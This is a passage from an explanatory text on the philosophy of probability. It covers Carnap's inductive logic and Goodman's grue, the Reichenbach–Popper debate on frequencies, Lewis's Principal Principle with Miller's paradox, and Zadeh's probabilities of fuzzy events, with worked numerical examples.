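Carnap first responded by requiring that the language be complete, with enough predicates to express every qualitative attribute of the individuals. No working science could be sure of meeting this requirement. He later required instead that adding further families of predicates leave the existing values unchanged. The textbook chapter *Logical (Conditional) Probability* includes this requirement among his axioms. In the patient example, keeping λ fixed at 2 however many kinds there are removes the problem, because "recovers" still covers half of the kinds and the answer is still 3/4.

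Dividing a property more finely causes a different problem. Carnap took four balls, each blue or white. There are five structure descriptions, so m* gives the hypothesis that all four are white a probability of 1/5. If the language has separate words for light blue and dark blue, there are fifteen structure descriptions, and the same hypothesis gets 1/15. In 1955 Carnap avoided the contradiction by applying the method to only one division of properties, the one that draws every distinction relevant to the inquiry. In his last work he instead based a colour's initial probability on its share of the space of all possible colours. Splitting blue into two shades would then not change white's share.

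But people can map the space of colours in more than one way, and the shares depend on the map. Maher answers that any natural map will probably agree well enough with our vague initial judgements, and that if it doesn't, we should choose another. This is sensible, but it means that our judgements about probability help select the map rather than come from it.

### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman devised the best-known example of how much depends on vocabulary. In a version with an invented date, a thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2100 and it is blue. If thirty emeralds have been examined so far and all were green, then all thirty were also grue.

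In a language whose only basic predicate is "green", c* gives a probability of 31/32 that an emerald nobody will examine until 2101 is green. If the only basic predicate is "grue", c* gives a probability of 31/32 that the same emerald is grue, which for this emerald means blue. The two answers cannot both be right, because nothing is both green and blue all over, and the probabilities add up to more than 1.

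Whether a color word needs a date in its definition depends on the vocabulary a speaker starts with. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue if examined before 2100, otherwise green) would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, otherwise bleen", and could call "green" artificial for the same reason we might call "grue" artificial. The formula for c* gives no basis for choosing one vocabulary over the other.

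Carnap excluded "grue" by requiring each basic predicate to belong to a single modality, his word for a type of property such as colour, shape or age. "Grue" combines colour with time. Critics replied that one could call this combination a modality too. Carnap conceded that the concept of modality needed further clarification, while Maher considers Carnap's examples clear enough for any reader of good will. Maher is probably right that we can recognize the intended predicates, but we have to do so before we calculate anything, and the calculation does not explain why colours are a better guide to unexamined emeralds than mixtures of colour and date.

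### Laws with probability zero

A law such as "all things are F" raises a difficulty even when everyone agrees on the vocabulary. With one predicate and N individuals, there are N + 1 structure descriptions, and the law is true in only one, so its initial probability under m* is 1/(N + 1). This is 1/4 for three patients and about one in a million for a million patients, and it tends to 0 as N grows. For a language with infinitely many names, Carnap took this limit as the value, so the law has probability 0. No number of favourable observations can then raise it, because m(h and e) is 0 whatever e is.

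If the first s individuals are all F, the probability that the next one will be F is (s + 1)/(s + 2), while the probability of the law that all N individuals are F is (s + 1)/(N + 1). If there are a million individuals and the first thousand are all F, the prediction has a probability of about 0.999 and the law has a probability of about 0.001.

| Hypothesis after 1,000 favourable cases | Probability under m* |
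|---|---|
| The next individual is F | 0.999 |
| The next 100 are all F | 0.909 |
| The next 1,000 are all F | 0.500 |
| All million are F | 0.001 |

These values are consistent because each further individual is another chance for the law to fail. The probability that all the remaining cases conform is a product of very many numbers slightly below 1.

Carnap replied that people who call a law well confirmed seldom mean that it has no exception anywhere. An engineer who relies on the laws of mechanics needs them to hold for this bridge, or perhaps for all the bridges that engineers will build in the next thousand years, but not for every instance in the universe. Carnap therefore defined the instance confirmation of a law as the probability that one new individual will conform to it. This probability does not depend on how many individuals there are. He also thought that we can make predictions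 without the law. Someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, can expect the next swan to be white without forming a view about all swans.

Instance confirmation explains well why it is reasonable to cross the bridge. It is a less convincing account of what scientists mean when they say that evidence supports a law, because a refuted law can still have a high instance confirmation. If 999 of the first 1,000 swans are white and one is black, the law that all swans are white is false, but under c* the next swan is white with probability 1000/1002, or about 0.998. Carnap noted that, with a small fixed number of exceptions, instance confirmation approaches 1 as the sample grows. So instance confirmation measures how safely one can rely on a law in the next case, even if the law is false.

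The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka took the other route in the 1960s and built systems in which laws have positive probability from the start. He began by giving weight to hypotheses about which kinds of individual exist at all, and only then to the ways in which individuals might be distributed among those kinds. A simplified version shows the effect. Reserve a weight of 1/10 for "everything is F" in an infinite world, and spread the other 9/10 according to m*. After s favourable cases, the probability that everything is F is

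0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/(s + 1)).

This value is 0.55 after ten cases and 0.92 after a hundred. *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations* (Holm, 2013) reaches a similar result differently, using a rule that corrects the inductive method itself as uniform evidence comes in.

Both approaches show that an inductive logic can learn laws. But the reserved 1/10 is another number that does not follow from the meanings of "everything" and F. It is also impossible to reserve some weight for every law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that for any computable measure there is a computable hypothesis whose probability never approaches 1, even if every observation agrees with it. Carnap took up Putnam's suggestion that acceptance might depend on which hypotheses scientists have proposed, and in what order. Such a method would use the history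 of science as well as the contents of h and e.

### Pure inductive logic

Mathematicians have continued the part of Carnap's project that does not depend on finding the one correct measure. In pure inductive logic, they ask what probabilities a rational agent should give to sentences before learning anything about the world, and they study general principles that might constrain the answer. They leave the predicates uninterpreted, treating "green" and "grue" alike as mere symbols, and so set Goodman's problem aside. The logician Jeffrey Paris and his collaborators have extended many of Carnap's results to wider classes of measures and to relations, such as "x is heavier than y", where Carnap had worked mostly with properties.

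Some attractive principles conflict. One seemingly cautious principle is that sentences about different individuals should be independent when nothing connects them. This prevents learning, because "a recovers" could then never affect the probability that b recovers.

Symmetry and the λ-condition also conflict with giving positive probability to every sentence that could be true, which is why laws ended up with probability zero in Carnap's systems. In a language with at least two predicates, the measures that satisfy symmetry and a form of the λ-condition that treats all kinds alike are exactly those of the λ-continuum, and none of them gives every such sentence positive probability. Every measure with λ above 0 gives "everything is F" probability 0 in an infinite world. Keeping symmetry while giving laws positive probability therefore requires giving up the λ-condition. Hintikka gave it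 up by making the probability that the next individual is of a given kind also depend on how many different kinds have turned up so far.

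## Can the probability of a hypothesis be reduced to a frequency?

When 20 of 30 patients have recovered, our confidence that the next one will recover is about 2/3. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach argued that the word "probability" always refers to a frequency, whether or not people notice it, even when they call a single event, a historical claim or a scientific theory probable. If he is right, our confidence about the next patient is simply the frequency of recovery, and Carnap's probability1 is only a way of talking about probability2.

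### Counting truths instead of events

Reichenbach agreed that probability can belong either to events or to propositions, but he thought the difference was harmless. Applying the predicate "throw x shows a one" to each throw of a die in turn produces a series of propositions, some true and some false. The frequency of truths in this series is the same as the frequency of ones among the throws. The two kinds of frequency obey the same laws, and this sameness of structure is what Reichenbach meant by "identity".

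Other claims have no obvious series, so Reichenbach looked for one. He thought it highly probable that Napoleon was ill during the battle of Leipzig, and less probable that Kaspar Hauser, a foundling who appeared in Nuremberg in 1828, was the son of a prince. The reports of Napoleon's illness come from a type of chronicle that has usually proved accurate when checked, while the stories about Hauser come from a type that often has not. Reichenbach took the probability of each claim to be how frequently checks have confirmed reports of its type.

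Reichenbach's main argument was that nobody can test a probability that concerns only one case. If someone expects a die to land above one with probability 5/6, a single throw tells them nothing about that number, because either result is compatible with both 5/6 and 3/4. A long series of throws can distinguish the two. Reichenbach held that a statement has meaning only if observations can bear on it, so he concluded that probabilities always concern classes.

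That seems to leave out what we most want to know. On this view, a doctor who says that our friend will probably die is giving the death rate among similar patients, and our friend may survive. Reichenbach replied that we ask for probabilities because we have to act, and that someone who always relies on such rates will be right most often over a lifetime. He called the prediction a posit, a statement we treat as true without knowing whether it is, much as a gambler backs a horse. The frequency determines the posit's weight. Later, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, he described the probability of an individual statement as a "fictitious property" that we transfer to it from the class.

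This explains well why death rates should matter to someone with one sick friend. It explains less well what the doctor's words mean, because a number can be a good guide to one case without being a statement about other cases. The argument from testing also assumes that a probability statement is a prediction, which Carnap denied for probability1.

The frequency definition has a problem even for events. Reichenbach identified probability in an endless series with the limit that the frequency approaches. In the series 1, 2, 3 and so on, each number occurs once, so each has a limiting frequency of 0, yet the frequency of "some whole number" is 1. Limiting frequencies can therefore violate Kolmogorov's additional axiom, which would require the frequency of "some whole number" to be the sum of these zeros, 0. Glymour and Eberhardt (2025), in *Notes to Hans Reichenbach*, agree with the philosopher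 Bas van Fraassen that much scientific inference needs this axiom. In *Relative Frequencies*, van Fraassen wrote that the limiting-frequency definition "cannot be true", but he defended Reichenbach's view that the claims of statistical theories in physics concern only actual frequencies.

### A law that fails half the time

The philosopher of science Karl Popper objected to extending this view to scientific hypotheses, first in German in 1934 and then in English in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). He accepted that "this throw will be a one" could get its probability from a series of throws. But a scientific hypothesis is usually a law, such as "all swans are white". Reichenbach had written that the assertions of natural science are really sequences of statements, and Popper asked which statements the sequence for a law would contain.

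The most natural way to reduce a law's probability to a frequency is to take the observations that could agree or conflict with the law and find the fraction that agree. If every second swan is black, the law that all swans are white would have a probability of 1/2, even though a single black swan is enough to show that it is false.

The figure of 1/2 measures how often the predicate "swan x is white" is true. The law is the proposition that this predicate is true of every swan, so if the frequency is 1/2, the law is false. Popper's example works because Reichenbach's method treats the frequency of the predicate as the probability of the proposition.

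Popper then tried to repair the proposal by assigning probability 0 to any clearly refuted law and looking for a measure that applies only to laws that have survived so far. Comparing the tests a law has passed with all the tests not yet attempted always gives 0, because the possible tests are unlimited. Comparing favourable results with indecisive ones gives more varied numbers, but a clumsy experimenter gets more indecisive results, and the law would become less probable for that reason alone.

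He also denied that a law is a sequence of observations. "All swans are white" does not imply that there is a white swan in any particular place, only that there is no swan of another colour there. There are infinitely many of these negative statements, and observers can only ever have found a finite number to be false, so the frequency of those not found false is 1. If we took this frequency as the law's probability, even a law with a hundred known exceptions would have the highest possible probability.

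The remaining option was to treat the law as one of a series of hypotheses and ask what fraction of them are true. Popper objected that we never know that a law is true, and that if we did, we would hardly need its probability. We can instead count the hypotheses that nobody has refuted. In an infinite series, their frequency is again 1 if only finitely many hypotheses have been refuted. If one hypothesis in a series of four has been refuted, the frequency is 3/4, and every hypothesis in the series gets that probability, including the refuted one.

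### Reichenbach's reply and what survives of it

In his 1935 review of the book, translated as *Induction and probability* (1978), Reichenbach called Popper's theses "completely untenable". According to Popper, Reichenbach offered two ways to calculate a theory's probability, one based on the share of its testable statements that turn out true and the other on the share of successes in a class of theories. Popper observed with some irony that this roughly summarized the pages Reichenbach was attacking.

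By 1938 Reichenbach had a fuller answer, in which a theory has more than one probability. Quantum theory, for instance, predicts many observations, each with its own probability, and Reichenbach multiplied these to get a first-level probability for the theory. He assigned a second-level probability to the assumption that quantum theory is true, equal to the proportion of successful theories among those that physicists have produced.

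Multiplying avoids Popper's 1/2, since one refuted prediction reduces the whole product to 0. But it also lowers the probability of theories that predict a lot. A theory with a thousand independent predictions, each with a probability of 0.99, would have a probability of about 0.00004. In an appendix added to the English edition, Popper used a product of this kind to argue that every universal law has probability 0 in an infinite universe. Whiting (2014), in *Applying Popper's Probability*, replies that infinitely many factors below 1 need not multiply to 0. If the factors are 1 − 1/4, 1 − 1/9, 1 − 1/16 and so on, the product approaches 1/2. Popper's argument also assumes that the predictions are independent, but success in one test of a theory usually makes success in the next more likely.

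Reichenbach's most concrete example was the speed of light, which Albert Michelson had measured as 299,796 km/s with an average error of 4 km/s. Reichenbach read this as a probability of 2/3 that the speed lies between 299,792 and 299,800 km/s. Allowing a slightly wider range, 0.0052% of the value, he calculated a probability above 99.99% that the speed is constant. These probabilities are based on how measurements scatter, which is a matter of frequency. They support the claim that the speed is constant to within that range, but give much less support to the rest of Einstein's theory.

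The second-level probability has lasted better. Sznajder (2021), in *Probability and confirmation in logical empiricism*, reports that Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon worked out the details, and that the procedure is essentially the same as modern hierarchical Bayesian methods. These methods use data about a group of hypotheses to help set the starting probability of each member, then update that probability on new evidence by Bayes's rule.

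Suppose that 20 of 100 earlier theories of some kind succeeded, so a new one starts at 0.2. It predicts with certainty a result that would otherwise have a probability of 0.1. If the result occurs, the theory's probability rises to

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.71.

If the result does not occur, the probability falls to 0. This deals with Popper's objection that a refuted hypothesis would keep its probability of 3/4. The frequency in the series is only the starting value, and a theory known to be refuted also belongs to the narrower class of refuted theories, where the frequency of true theories is 0.

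Popper's other complaint, that nobody can count the true theories, is harder to answer. Reichenbach used a high first-level probability in place of truth, so his method counts theories that have succeeded so far. Newton's mechanics, for example, would have counted as a success for two centuries. Reichenbach also admitted that there were no adequate statistics of theories and that scientists had to rely on rough impressions, as when they distrust a new account of the universe's evolution because earlier ones did badly.

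The reduction works best when a repeatable process produces the hypotheses. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two urns and then draws a ball from the chosen urn. The hypothesis that the ball came from the first urn has an initial probability of 1/2, which is the frequency with which the coin toss selects that urn. *The scope of Bayesian reasoning* also treats urns as hypotheses with a probability distribution over them. But no known procedure selects laws of nature in this way. Frequencies can therefore supply the starting probability of some hypotheses, which is a much weaker claim than Reichenbach's that all probabilities are frequencies.

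### Twenty out of thirty

In 1945 Carnap answered the identity view with the kind of case that suits it best, in which 20 of 30 observed things have a certain property and we predict that the next one will have it too. The evidence confirms the prediction to a degree of about 2/3, or exactly 21/32 if we use c*. An identity theorist will say that the 2/3 came from counting, so the probability1 is an empirical frequency.

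Carnap replied that the frequency is part of the evidence. "20 of the 30 have the property" is a factual sentence. "This evidence confirms the prediction to degree 2/3" relates that sentence to the prediction without asserting that the evidence is true. If a clerk miscounted and only 10 things had the property, the evidence sentence is false, but it still supports the prediction to degree 2/3. The corrected evidence supports the prediction to a degree of about 1/3. Both statements of support are true, even though the two counts cannot both be correct.

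The degree of confirmation can also change while the frequency stays fixed. With λ at 30, the same 20 cases out of 30 give a degree of confirmation of only 0.583. The two therefore cannot be the same thing.

Lehrer (1993), in *Carnap and Reichenbach on Probability with Neurath the Winner*, concludes that Carnap's and Reichenbach's theories do not compete, because they are two interpretations of one calculus. This is right about the mathematics but leaves out part of their disagreement. Reichenbach maintained that a degree of confirmation defined by the relation between evidence and hypothesis had no "predictional value", which raises the question of why anyone should bet according to a relation between sentences.

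Carnap conceded that one can read probability1 as the best estimate of a probability2, as in his example of the sample from Chicago. This holds for any measure that treats unobserved individuals alike. Given the evidence, each of them has the same probability p of having the property, so the expected number with the property among n of them is n × p, and the expected frequency is n × p divided by n, which is p.

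A small example shows that this does little to turn one concept into the other. Suppose two patients have recovered after taking a drug, and two more are about to take it. We can use c* to calculate the probability of each possible frequency of recovery in the second pair.

| Frequency of recovery in the second pair | Probability1 | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (both recover) | 0.6 | 0.60 |
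| 1/2 (one recovers) | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| 0 (neither recovers) | 0.1 | 0 |

The estimate is 0.75, which is also the probability1 that the third patient will recover. But the actual frequency in a pair of patients can only be 0, 1/2 or 1, so the best estimate of the frequency is a value it cannot have.

The concession is also less useful for laws. A law has no frequency of its own, only a truth value, which we can write as 1 or 0. The best estimate of that value is the probability that the law is true times 1, plus the probability that it is false times 0, which equals the probability we started with.

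### When the two numbers should agree

An estimate differs from the true frequency because the evidence leaves several frequencies open and the estimate averages over them. If the evidence states the frequency in the whole population, there is nothing to average, and probability1 must equal that frequency, provided nothing else in the evidence distinguishes the individual from the other members. For example, if the evidence says that 70% of Ann's population are adults and doesn't otherwise distinguish her, the probability1 that she is an adult is 0.70. Philosophers call this step from a known frequency to a single case direct inference. The frequency in a sample is not enough, because λ can still affect the estimate.

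Lewis's 1980 paper, "A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance", gave a similar rule for credence and objective chance, the two concepts he preferred to Carnap's. He called it the Principal Principle. Let C be a reasonable person's credence before receiving any evidence, A an event, x a number, and E any further evidence that is admissible. Then

C(A, given that the chance of A is x, and E) = x.

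Evidence is admissible, roughly, if it affects what we should believe about A only by affecting what we should believe about the chance of A. Records of past tosses of a coin are normally admissible, while a reliable report of how the next toss will land is not. Lewis imagined a coin that has an off-centre weight and has landed heads in 86 of 100 tosses. The record is a strong reason to doubt that the chance of heads on the next toss is 50%, but someone who is nevertheless certain of that chance should believe in heads to degree 0.5, because the record bears on the outcome only as evidence about the chance.

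A person who is unsure of the chance of an event should average the possible chances, weighted by how likely each seems. If a patient's chance of recovery is either 0.5 or 0.8, and the two seem equally likely, the right credence in recovery is 0.65. This average has the same form as Carnap's estimate, with chances in place of frequencies.

The ordinary axioms of probability do not imply Lewis's principle. A person could be certain that a coin's chance of heads is 0.5, believe in heads to degree 0.9, and still satisfy the axioms. Such a person seems unreasonable, and Reichenbach could explain this by noting that bets at those odds would lose money in the long run. Carnap could appeal to the symmetry of his measures when the evidence gives a frequency. Either way, the two numbers must be made to agree by a principle that connects two different things. No such principle would be necessary if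 a probability1 were a frequency by definition.

### One patient, two classes

A chance in Lewis's sense belongs to a particular event at a particular time. Doctors and insurers mostly know frequencies, which belong to classes. Every person is a member of many classes, and the difficulty of choosing among them is called the reference class problem.

Reichenbach's example was a man of forty with tuberculosis. To use invented figures, suppose a city has 10,000 men aged forty, of whom 50 die within a year (0.5%), and 2,000 tuberculosis patients of all ages, of whom 400 die (20%). The man belongs to both groups, so direct inference gives him two probabilities of dying, one forty times the other.

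Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics, here the men of forty who have tuberculosis. If there are 100 of them and 10 die, the man's probability of dying is 10%. But we cannot work out this figure from the other two, which are consistent with any death rate from 0% to 50% among these men.

There is a good argument for narrowing the class when we can. Reichenbach imagined a class in which an event happens half the time, so always betting on the event wins 50% of the bets. The class turns out to have two equal parts, with the event happening in 1/4 of the cases in the first and 3/4 in the second. Someone who bets against the event in the first part and for it in the second wins 75% of the bets.

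But the rule gives no answer if nobody has kept records for men of forty with tuberculosis. Only the two wider classes are then available, and neither is narrower because neither contains the other. We also can't keep narrowing the class indefinitely. The narrowest class contains only this man, and its death rate is either 0 or 1, but we learn which only after the outcome we wanted to predict. Reichenbach therefore had to require reliable statistics. Sznajder argues that this requirement is circular, because judging statistics stable enough to use already involves an inductive judgement about how they will continue.

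Carnap's approach replaces the choice between classes with a choice between measures. He required people to use all their relevant evidence, so both death rates go into the evidence sentence, along with the man's age and illness. Each measure then gives a single degree of confirmation. The two rates alone don't determine that degree, because it also depends on how much weight the measure gives each rate, and different measures weight them differently.

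### Miller's paradox

A final puzzle seemed to show that any principle linking the two numbers leads to contradiction. The philosopher David Miller published it in 1966, before Lewis stated the Principal Principle, but it applies to that principle as well. Here is the rule again, without the further evidence:

C(A, given that the chance of A is x) = x.

If x can be any number, it seems that we may replace it with "the chance of not-A", since that is a number too. This gives

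C(A, given that the chance of A equals the chance of not-A) = the chance of not-A.

The chances of A and not-A add up to 1, so they are equal only when both are 1/2. The condition is therefore that the chance of A is 1/2, and by the original rule the credence on the left must be 1/2. It follows that the chance of not-A is 1/2. Since A can be any event, every event would have a chance of 1/2.

The usual resolution requires x to stand for a definite number, whereas "the chance of not-A" is a description whose value depends on the facts. Let A be the recovery of the patient whose chance of recovering is either 0.5 or 0.8, and suppose it is actually 0.8, so the chance of not-A is 0.2. Under the condition that the two chances are equal, the description refers to 0.5, but on the right-hand side, outside the condition, it refers to the actual value, 0.2. The substitution therefore puts two different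 numbers where the rule requires the same one. The contradiction disappears when numerals are used in both places, because the rule then requires only that the credence be 0.5 if the chance is 0.5 and 0.8 if the chance is 0.8.

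## How did Zadeh define the probability of a fuzzy event?

The hypotheses in the last three sections are either true or false, but "the person drawn is elderly" can be partly true. As before, the degree to which a person is elderly is 0 for anyone under 40, 0.2 for people aged 40 to 64 and 0.9 for people aged 65 or over. Kolmogorov's theory does not assign a probability to a class with partial membership. Zadeh defined one in *Probability Measures of Fuzzy Events* (1968), three years after he introduced fuzzy sets.

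### From members to degrees

An ordinary event's probability is the average of its characteristic function. Zadeh kept the average and put a membership function in place of the characteristic function. If the outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, and μ(x) is the degree to which x belongs to the fuzzy set A, then

P(A) = μ(x₁)p₁ + μ(x₂)p₂ + … + μ(xₙ)pₙ.

For "elderly" this comes to

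0 × 0.30 + 0 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.05 + 0.135 = 0.185.

When every degree is 0 or 1, the sum is the total probability of the members, so ordinary events keep their original probabilities. For example, "adult" still has probability 0.70.

On a continuous scale an integral replaces the sum:

P(A) = ∫ μ(u) p(u) du,

where p is the probability density. Zadeh restated the definition in this form in *Fuzzy Sets as a Basis for a Theory of Possibility* (1978). One of his examples there is "young", which has degree 1 up to the age of 20 and then falls along a smooth curve, through 0.5 at 30, to 0 at 40. Suppose that ages in some population are spread evenly from 0 to 80. The years up to 20 count in full, and the curve between 20 and 40 is symmetrical, so those 20 years count as much as 10 full ones. The probability of "young" is therefore 30/80, or 0.375.

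The definition works only if the membership function has an average, so the function must meet the condition that Kolmogorov placed on random variables. A fuzzy set whose membership function meets this condition is a fuzzy event. Mathematically, a fuzzy event is therefore a random variable with values between 0 and 1, and its probability is its expectation. Zadeh kept the existing probability measure P and extended it to fuzzy events.

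### What the number measures

The figure 0.185 is the average degree to which a person is elderly. In a town of 1,000 people with our age structure, 250 people count as 0.2 each and 150 count as 0.9 each, which adds up to 185. No dividing line between the age bands produces 185 elderly people. If old age begins at 65 there are 150 of them, and if it begins at 40 there are 400. So 0.185 does not mean that 18.5% of people are elderly.

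Two towns can have the same average even if only one of them has clear cases of elderly people. If everyone in a town is between 40 and 64, the probability of the fuzzy event "elderly" there is 0.2. It is also 0.2 in a town where the word applies fully to a fifth of the residents and not at all to the others.

Someone can still estimate the number by drawing residents at random and averaging their degrees of membership in "elderly". Over a long series of draws, the average approaches 0.185. The same procedure for "adult" gives the relative frequency of adults, since every degree is 0 or 1, but the average for "elderly" is not a relative frequency because its degrees can fall in between.

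### Fuzziness and randomness

The formula combines probabilities with grades of membership. Zadeh insisted that these differ in kind, writing in *Theory of Fuzzy Sets* (1977) that fuzziness is "fundamentally different" from randomness. The probabilities 0.25 and 0.15 describe uncertainty about who will be drawn. The draw ends that uncertainty, but "elderly" still has no sharp boundary. The draw is just as uncertain for "adult", but that word has a sharp boundary, so the calculation needs only the probabilities.

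Zadeh's best-known illustration is about how many eggs a man called Hans eats for breakfast. Each number has both a possibility, which here means how easily Hans could eat that many, and a probability that he will.

| Eggs | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Probability | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

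Hans can easily eat three eggs, but he rarely does. The probabilities add up to 1 and the possibilities to 6. The probability of "two or three eggs" is the sum of the two probabilities, 0.9, while the possibility of "five or six eggs" is the larger of the two possibilities, 0.8.

Zadeh obtained possibilities from membership functions. If we know only that John is young, and 28 counts as young to a degree of about 0.7, then the possibility that John is 28 is also about 0.7. Zadeh saw only a loose link between possibility and probability, in that making an event less possible tends to make it less probable. He measured how well the possibilities and probabilities fit each other by multiplying each possibility by the matching probability and adding the products, which gives 1 for Hans. The same calculation gives the probability of a fuzzy event, here the event that Hans eats a number of eggs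 he finds easy to eat.

The examples show that the two scales can differ, but they do not show what a degree of 0.2 is or where it comes from. Zadeh thought of fuzzy sets as a complement to probability, not a replacement for it. He titled a 1995 paper "Probability theory and fuzzy logic are complementary rather than competitive", and referred readers to it in a later encyclopedia article, *Fuzzy Set Theory and Probability Theory*.

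### Laws that carry over

Several familiar laws follow easily from the definition. If one fuzzy set contains another, each term in its sum is at least as large, so its probability is at least as high. For example, "adult" contains "elderly", and its probability is 0.70, compared with 0.185 for "elderly".

The complement, "not elderly", has membership grade 1 − μ(x), whose average is 1 minus the average of μ(x). Its probability is therefore 1 − 0.185 = 0.815.

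For "or" and "and", Zadeh had taken the larger and the smaller of two degrees. The larger of two numbers plus the smaller is always the sum of both, and averaging this over the population gives

P(A or B) + P(A and B) = P(A) + P(B),

which is the addition law for ordinary events. Applied to "elderly" and "not elderly", it holds exactly:

0.935 + 0.065 = 0.185 + 0.815 = 1.

For an ordinary event and its complement, the two numbers on the left would be 1 and 0. The value 0.065 comes entirely from people to whom both descriptions partly apply. Those aged 40 to 64 contribute 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and those aged 65 or over contribute 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. The total measures how much of the population is a borderline case of "elderly", and it would be 0 if nobody were. It is not a 6.5% chance of drawing someone who both is and is not elderly.

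In Kolmogorov's theory, the complement rule holds because A and not-A never overlap and together cover everything. "Elderly" and "not elderly" overlap and leave a gap, but the overlap and the gap are the same size, 0.065, so they cancel out and the rule still holds.

Zadeh's probability satisfies Kolmogorov's three axioms in form when "and" takes the smaller of two degrees and "or" takes the larger. No fuzzy event has a negative probability, the whole population has probability 1, and the probabilities of two fuzzy events add up when no outcome belongs to both to any degree. But other operations can also stand for "and" and "or", and Provinský (2017) points out in *Floppy Logic* that Zadeh did not show when his probability satisfies the axioms. Montes, Hernández and colleagues found in *Characterization of continuous t-norms compatible with Zadeh's probability of fuzzy events* (2013) that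 this depends almost entirely on the choice of operations.

One alternative "or", for example, squares the two degrees, adds them and takes the square root, capping the result at 1. The matching "and" gives 0 for two degrees of 0.2. Two fuzzy events A and B with degree 0.2 everywhere would then have nothing in common, so the probability of "A or B" ought to be 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, but this "or" makes it 0.28.

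### Why independence uses the product

Two ordinary events are independent if the probability that both occur is the product of their probabilities. To extend this to fuzzy events, Zadeh did not use the smaller of two degrees for "both". He multiplied the degrees. Writing AB for the fuzzy set with degree μ_A(x) × μ_B(x), he called A and B independent if

P(AB) = P(A) × P(B).

We can see the reason for the change by drawing two people from our population, returning the first before drawing the second. Neither draw affects the other, so "the first is elderly" and "the second is elderly" should be independent. If we multiply the degrees, the average over all pairs of people is 0.185 × 0.185, or about 0.034, as the multiplication law requires. If we take the smaller degree, the average is about 0.048, which would make the draws look connected. In 1978 Zadeh therefore limited the multiplication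 law for the smaller degree to independent events that are not fuzzy.

Zadeh's theory has two versions of "A and B", which agree for ordinary events and differ for fuzzy ones. If an outcome belongs to A to degree a and to B to degree b, one version uses the smaller of a and b, and the other uses their product, ab. The probability of "elderly and not elderly" is 0.065 with the first and 0.0535 with the second. The product version has its own "or", with degree a + b − ab, and the addition law also holds when these two are used together.

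### Elderly, given elderly

Conditional probability follows the same pattern. Baldwin, Lawry and Martin (1996), in *A Note on Probability / Possibility Consistency for Fuzzy Events*, give Zadeh's formula as one case of a general scheme in which one divides the probability of "A and B" by the probability of B. In Zadeh's case "and" is the product:

P(A given B) = P(AB) / P(B).

The probability of "elderly" given "adult" is 0.185/0.70, or about 0.26. The numerator is the probability of "elderly", 0.185, because everyone in this population who is elderly to any degree is an adult. For the same reason, the probability of "adult" given "elderly" is 0.185/0.185 = 1.

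The surprise comes when A and B are the same. Squaring the degrees of "elderly" gives 0.04 and 0.81, so the probability of "elderly" given "elderly" is

(0.04 × 0.25 + 0.81 × 0.15) / 0.185 = 0.1315 / 0.185 ≈ 0.71.

For an ordinary event the answer is always 1, provided the event has a positive probability.

The figure of 0.71 is a weighted average. Conditioning on "elderly" weights each person by the degree to which the word applies, so people aged 40 to 64 have 0.05/0.185 = 27% of the weight and people aged 65 or over have 73%. The average degree of "elderly" with these weights is 0.27 × 0.2 + 0.73 × 0.9 = 0.71. It is below 1 because the word does not apply fully to anyone in the population.

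That is a sensible answer if the question is how elderly, on average, the people we count as elderly are, but a poor one if "given that the person is elderly" states a premise we have accepted. It is also odd that conditioning on "elderly" a second time raises the share of people aged 65 or over from 73% to 92%. Conditioning on an ordinary event twice gives the same result as conditioning on it once, and it is hard to see why repeating a piece of information should change anything.

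If the formula used the smaller of the two degrees instead of their product, the probability of "elderly" given "elderly" would be 1, since the smaller of a number and itself is that number. But the probability of "not elderly" given "elderly" would then be 0.065/0.185, or 0.35, and the two conditional probabilities would add up to 1.35. With the product, they are 0.71 and 0.29, which add up to 1. Smets (1982) proposed axioms that could justify Zadeh's definition. One version postulates that the conditional probabilities of a fuzzy event and its complement, given any fuzzy event, add up to 1.

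A simple case shows that the conflict is general. Let A be a fuzzy event that has degree 1/2 for everybody. Its complement also has degree 1/2 for everybody, so A and not-A are the same fuzzy set and must have the same probability given A. If these probabilities add up to 1, as Smets's postulate requires, each must be 1/2. So no rule that depends only on degrees and probabilities can satisfy the postulate and also make the probability of A given A equal 1 in every case. Zadeh's formula satisfies the postulate, which is why it gives 0.71 instead of 1.

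### Later ways of conditioning

Baldwin and colleagues proposed two definitions based on thresholds. A threshold turns a fuzzy set into an ordinary one, made up of everything whose degree is at least as high as the threshold. At a threshold of 0.1, "elderly" becomes the set of people of 40 or over, and at 0.5 it becomes the set of people of 65 or over. If someone picks the threshold at random between 0 and 1, the average probability of the resulting set is

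0.2 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.185,

which is Zadeh's value. Baldwin and colleagues applied the same procedure to conditional probability, where there are two fuzzy sets to convert. One of their definitions uses separate random thresholds for the two sets, and the other uses a single threshold for both.

Neither definition gives a value when our "elderly" is the condition, because a threshold of 0.95 leaves nobody to condition on. If people of 65 or over have degree 1 instead of 0.9, the probability of "elderly" rises to 0.20, and the definitions compare as follows.

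| Way of conditioning | Elderly, given elderly | Not elderly, given elderly | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zadeh's product | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Smaller degree | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 |
| One threshold | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 |

With a single threshold, "elderly" becomes the same ordinary set on both sides, so the answer is 1, but the sum is too large. With separate thresholds, the sum is right but the answer is below 1, though closer to 1 than under Zadeh's formula.

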